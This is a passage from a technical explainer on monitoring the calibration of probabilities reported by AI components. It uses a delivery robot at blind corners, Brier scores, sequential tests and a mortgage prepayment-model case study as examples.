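and a single corner that the robot enters after reporting 0.08 proves a violation. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, describe a monitor that could do this for an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera and a neural network. It can read the network's outputs and confidence values, and if they break a rule, it can switch to a simpler backup or stop the aircraft.

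But the robot can obey the rule even when the probability it reports is wrong. At the blind corner from the section on models, fog that cuts the detection rate to 40 per cent raises the probability of an undetected person to about 0.066. Software that still assumes the dry-weather rate reports 0.012, so the robot enters and the monitor for the rule detects no violation.

To check the probability, the monitor needs a record of whether somebody was behind the corner. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) note in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that the inputs a neural network receives in operation come without correct answers. They propose monitoring substitutes, as engineers do when outcomes arrive late. The delivery robot can check more directly by looking again once it has turned the corner. However, if it uses the same detector in the same fog, it will miss some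 of the same people. A separate sensor or a person reviewing the video would give more reliable outcomes.

### Grouping the reports

One outcome can't refute a stated probability strictly between 0 and 1, just as one failure couldn't refute the 0.99 requirement. Foster and Hart (2021) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that the evidence against a weather forecaster comes from many days. An example is rain on only 40 per cent of the days when the forecast chance of rain was 70 per cent.

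A calibration test therefore groups the reports by their value and compares each value with the observed frequency in that group, as Stoller and colleagues did with their predictions. The next table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented approaches to blind corners.

| Reported probability | Approaches | Somebody present | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
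| 0.10 | 300 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of approaches, is

$$0.5 \times 0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.031.$$

Researchers call this the expected calibration error. It is never quite zero on a finite record, and even correct probabilities would produce an average gap of about 0.012 with these numbers of approaches. The last row has the largest gap, but chance could easily explain it. The first row is the problem, because 25 or more people in 500 independent approaches would be extremely unlikely if 0.02 were correct. It is also the only row in which the rule lets the robot enter.

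The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities. With *y<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 if somebody was there and 0 if not, it is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2 = \frac{24.2+31.8+50}{1000} = 0.106,$$

where the three numbers are the totals for the three rows. In the first row, for example, 25 errors of 0.98 and 475 errors of 0.02 give 25 × 0.98² + 475 × 0.02² = 24.2.

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, describe a classic way to split this score. If *f<sub>p</sub>* is the observed frequency in the group with reported probability *p*, and *w<sub>p</sub>* is that group's share of all the reports, then

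$$B = \underbrace{\sum_p w_p\,(p-f_p)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_p w_p\,f_p(1-f_p)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

For the table, the two parts are 0.001 and 0.105. The second part, refinement, is low when the groups separate corners with people from corners without them. Correcting the reported values to 0.05, 0.12 and 0.45 would reduce the first part to zero but leave refinement unchanged.

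### Calibrated but useless

Calibration alone doesn't require the software to separate dangerous corners from safe ones. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, notes that a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, compare three forecasters in a place where dry and rainy days alternate:

| Forecast for dry days | Forecast for rainy days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
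|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | no | 0.01 |

The third forecaster fails the calibration test but is far more useful than the first, as the Brier scores show.

This weakness can make the robot dangerous. Suppose somebody is present at 3 per cent of corners and the software always reports 0.03. The reports are calibrated and the robot obeys the rule, yet it enters every corner, including the 30 in every 1,000 where somebody is standing. With the detector from the earlier example, in dry weather, it would enter only about 3 of those 30. The Brier score is about 0.029 for the constant report and 0.020 for the detector. The score has no natural pass mark, because the best possible score depends on how predictable people are, but a monitor can use the constant report's score as a minimum standard.

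Calibration still matters because people set thresholds assuming that the reported probabilities match how often the events happen. Foster and Hart (2021) describe a large online retailer whose forecasting model was badly calibrated, so the ordering team had learned to buy more than it suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team adjusted. A robot company could make the same mistake by updating its detector but keeping a threshold tuned to the old one.

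### Calibration in rain and at night

Good calibration over all conditions can also hide bad calibration in some of them. Suppose the software reports 0.02 on 1,000 approaches:

| Weather | Approaches | Somebody present | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 800 | 8 | 0.01 |
| Wet | 200 | 12 | 0.06 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |

The overall gap is zero, but in the rain people are present three times as often as the system reports, which is above the 0.05 limit. The monitor has to test each kind of weather separately to detect this. The engineer should choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, because anyone who searches enough groups afterwards will find one that looks bad by chance.

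Recent measurements suggest that the choice of detector can affect calibration more than the weather does. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured the expected calibration error of three types of object detector used in driving. The error of the YOLO detectors stayed within 0.03 in every condition. For Faster R-CNN it was 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain, and for DETR it was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. Even in clear weather, the confidence values of Faster R-CNN and DETR would be a poor basis for a rule with a threshold of 0.05.

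YOLO's low calibration error is only partly reassuring, because the study compares each detection's confidence with whether that detection is correct. A person YOLO misses completely has no confidence value to test. In the same study, YOLO's detections get worse at night while its calibration error stays low.

Taylor (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, looked at missed objects directly. With one confidence threshold for all conditions, a YOLO detector missed more than the permitted 20 per cent of objects in fog. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept it within the limit in every weather group of that dataset. But meeting the limit produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image across the conditions in two datasets, and a robot that braked for false alarms at the upper end of that range would hardly move. A delivery robot would also need a much stricter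 limit than 20 per cent.

Taylor's alternative starts from λ, the number of false alarms an operator would accept to avoid one missed object. The detector should then keep every detection whose calibrated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 19 this threshold is 0.05, so the robot's rule amounts to accepting 19 unnecessary stops to avoid missing one person.

### Why the software can't vouch for itself

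Dawid proved that a robot can't estimate its own calibration, even if its software updates its probabilities consistently. A forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who updates them each day with the latest outcomes, must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, whether or not he actually will be. This holds for any selection of days, provided that he decides whether to include a day before its outcome is known.

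Suppose that over many days, 80 per cent of maximum temperatures exceed the value that the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance of being exceeded. Anyone else would conclude that his forecasts are too low. But by his own probabilities, each day had an independent 50 per cent chance of exceeding the value, so he has to regard the record as an extraordinary coincidence. For the same reason, an engineer can't test the robot's model by using it to compute the probability that it is miscalibrated. The test has to compare the reported probabilities with outcomes from outside the model.

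### Passing the test without knowing anything

No fixed forecasting rule is calibrated in every possible world. Foster and Hart (2021) give the example of a place where it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50 per cent, so the forecasts can never match how often it rains. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, had already shown that no set of starting beliefs can guarantee calibration.

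Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise his forecasts can get as close to perfect calibration as he likes on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about the weather. Their 2011 survey proves a slightly weaker version by treating forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities by which Nature chooses the weather, he could state them, rounded to a fixed list of values, and be almost calibrated. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomised strategy does equally well without this knowledge.

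Foster and Hart call such strategies "backcasting". The forecaster uses the record so far to choose forecasts whose errors tend to cancel earlier errors, whatever the weather does next.

A good calibration record therefore doesn't prove that software models pedestrians' behavior well. More elaborate tests don't solve the problem either. The survey reports a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that if a test reaches a verdict in a fixed time and almost always passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities, some ignorant forecaster can pass it just as reliably.

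This is less damaging for a monitor than it sounds, because the backcasting strategy needs the outcomes of earlier forecasts. A neural network that calculates its probability from the current image, and gets no feedback about who was behind the corner, can't use it. The risk is greater for software that keeps adjusting its probabilities to match recent outcomes, since it may stay calibrated even after its images have become useless. Comparing its Brier score with that of the constant report would help detect this. A failed test still counts against the software, because correct probabilities rarely fail.

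Calibration has some value even when the forecaster is ignorant. If the reports stay calibrated and the robot enters a corner only when the reported probability is below 0.05, then in the long run somebody will be present at no more than about 5 per cent of the corners it enters. This guarantee applies to the overall frequency across a long record and doesn't make any particular corner safe.

It can also fail if people react to the reports. For example, a report of 0.06 makes the robot slow down, which may bring a pedestrian into its path. Foster and Vohra's guarantee holds even if Nature knows the forecaster's strategy, as long as it doesn't know the random forecast before the outcome is fixed. Foster and Hart give a version that holds even if Nature does know the forecast first. It uses deterministic forecasts and a weaker form of calibration that groups nearby values.

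### Testing calibration continuously

Recalculating the calibration gap after every corner creates the usual problem of repeated testing. An e-process, the running score from the section on continuous checking, solves it here too. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) constructs these scores for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, for example over temperatures.

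For the robot's yes-or-no reports, the monitor can bet that the odds of a person are three times as high as reported. If the report is *p*, it multiplies its score by

$$\frac{3}{1+2p}\ \text{if somebody is there,}\qquad \frac{1}{1+2p}\ \text{if not.}$$

The expected factor is 1 if *p* is correct, and lower if *p* is too high. The reports can therefore change from corner to corner without affecting the guarantee. For the first row of the table of 1,000 approaches, the score would end at about 2,600, above the alarm threshold of 20. This bet only detects reports that are too low, which are the dangerous ones.

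The method fails when the prediction periods overlap. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) multiplies the factors for forecasts one step ahead, but the product would lose its guarantee for longer horizons. Suppose the robot reports, once a second, the probability of coming too close within the next ten seconds. A single close approach then falls within the periods of ten reports. If all ten reports were 0.02, that one event would multiply the score by about 40,000 and set off an alarm even if every report had been correct. Using only every tenth report avoids the problem but delays the alarm.

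### A study of mortgage models

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies sequential testing to models that predict which borrowers will pay off their mortgages early, usually to refinance at a lower rate. When rates fall, many more borrowers do this than the model predicted. The lender then has to find out whether the model only underestimates how many borrowers will repay early or has also become worse at identifying which ones are more likely to.

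Xu describes the relation between the stated probability $\hat p$ and the true one *p* as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

The level α is 0 and the slope β is 1 if the model is calibrated. A change in α multiplies the odds for every loan by the same factor. A slope below 1 means the true odds differ less between loans than the predicted odds do.

The main test removes α by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and looking only at which loans they were. Suppose the model gives loan A ten times the odds of loan B, and exactly one of them ends early. The probability that it was A is

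$$\frac{10^{\beta}}{1+10^{\beta}},$$

which is 0.91 for a slope of 1 and 0.82 for a slope of 0.646. A refinancing wave multiplies the odds of both loans equally and cancels out. Each month, the monitor multiplies its score by a likelihood ratio that compares lower slopes with the limit of 0.646, and it raises an alarm at 20. If the slope never falls below the limit, the probability of an alarm is at most 5 per cent over the whole run, even if α changes every month.

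The limit of 0.646 sets how far the slope may fall from its initial value, so passing this test doesn't mean that the model is calibrated. The model was already overconfident when monitoring began, with an estimated slope of 0.759 in the initial period. Xu took the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval, 0.746, and subtracted 0.10 to get the limit.

The data came from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, and each monthly check used 20,000 loans. Xu kept the period from January 2016 to August 2025 aside until the analysis was set. One model was retrained every January and another stayed as it was in 2015. Besides the slope test, Xu ran a monitor for the level and a monitor for any change in the slope:

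| Monitor | Retrained model | Model frozen in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope below 0.646 | no alarm | no alarm |
| Level outside its tolerance | January 2018 | January 2018 |
| Any change in slope | upwards, August 2019 | downwards, April 2018 |

The frozen model's slope over the whole period was about 0.76, so the slope test correctly raised no alarm. The level alarms are harder to interpret because the level monitor assumes a slope of exactly 1. The monitor for slope changes guarantees only an average of 20 months before a false alarm. But in simulations with a constant slope, at most about 4 per cent of runs of this length produced a false alarm.

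Xu registered predictions in advance, which makes the results easier to judge. Xu predicted that a frozen model would set off a slope alarm and the retrained one would not. This happened in the development period, but in the later period neither model set off the alarm. Xu also predicted that the method would detect a decline in at most half the time the best rival needed. In a later simulated comparison, a version of the slope test took a median of 45 months and a rival took 16, although the rival raised an alarm in 81 per cent of runs in which only the level had changed. Xu chose the main slope test after seeing the outcomes on the loan data, so its performance there needs confirmation on new data.

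The guarantee depends on the straight-line relation and on loans being independent once the monthly level is fixed. For the retrained model, a check rejected the straight-line relation in 19 of the 116 later months, when we would expect about six rejections by chance.

A delivery robot could separate level from slope in the same way. A street festival mainly changes the level because it puts more people behind every corner, while a dirty lens lowers the slope because it makes the detector worse at telling which corners have people behind them. Adjusting the level might be enough to correct for the festival, but the dirty lens needs cleaning.

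### Combining reports from several modules

A safe encounter usually depends on several modules. Suppose the detector works with probability 0.99 and so do the brakes. If their failures never coincide, at least one of them fails in 2 per cent of encounters. If they always coincide, this happens in 1 per cent. With nothing known about their dependence, the probability that both work is therefore

$$0.98 \le P(\text{both work}) \le 0.99.$$

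Multiplying the two values gives 0.9801, which is correct if the failures are independent. With ten such modules, the probability that all of them work is between 0.90 and 0.99, so each would need to work with probability 0.999 to guarantee that all ten work with probability at least 0.99.

Multiplying probabilities is much riskier for backups, where only one module has to work. If a camera and a radar each miss 10 per cent of people, the probability that both miss the same person can be from 0 to 0.1. Assuming independence gives 0.01, which would just meet a requirement to detect people with probability 0.99. But if the same people are hard for both sensors to detect, the second sensor adds almost nothing.

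*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) studies how to combine the confidence values of several monitors, each of which checks one assumption behind a safety proof. If the assumptions meet the paper's conditions for independence, the product of the confidence values has a fairly small calibration error when the monitors are well calibrated and their outputs vary little. But according to the paper, users shouldn't rely on a low product being a cautious estimate, and averaging should do badly. For example, if one assumption holds with probability 0.99 and another with 0.5, the average is 0.745, but the probability that both hold is at most 0.5.

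Another of its methods fits a logistic regression to recorded data on whether all the assumptions held at the same time. This can partly account for dependence, but a formula fitted to data from dry days may be wrong in the rain. Combining the reported values carefully also doesn't correct errors in the values themselves. If two modules report 0.99 but really work with probability 0.96, the probability that both work could be as low as 0.92. The monitor should therefore also test the combined probability against outcomes, using the same groups and scores as for a single module.
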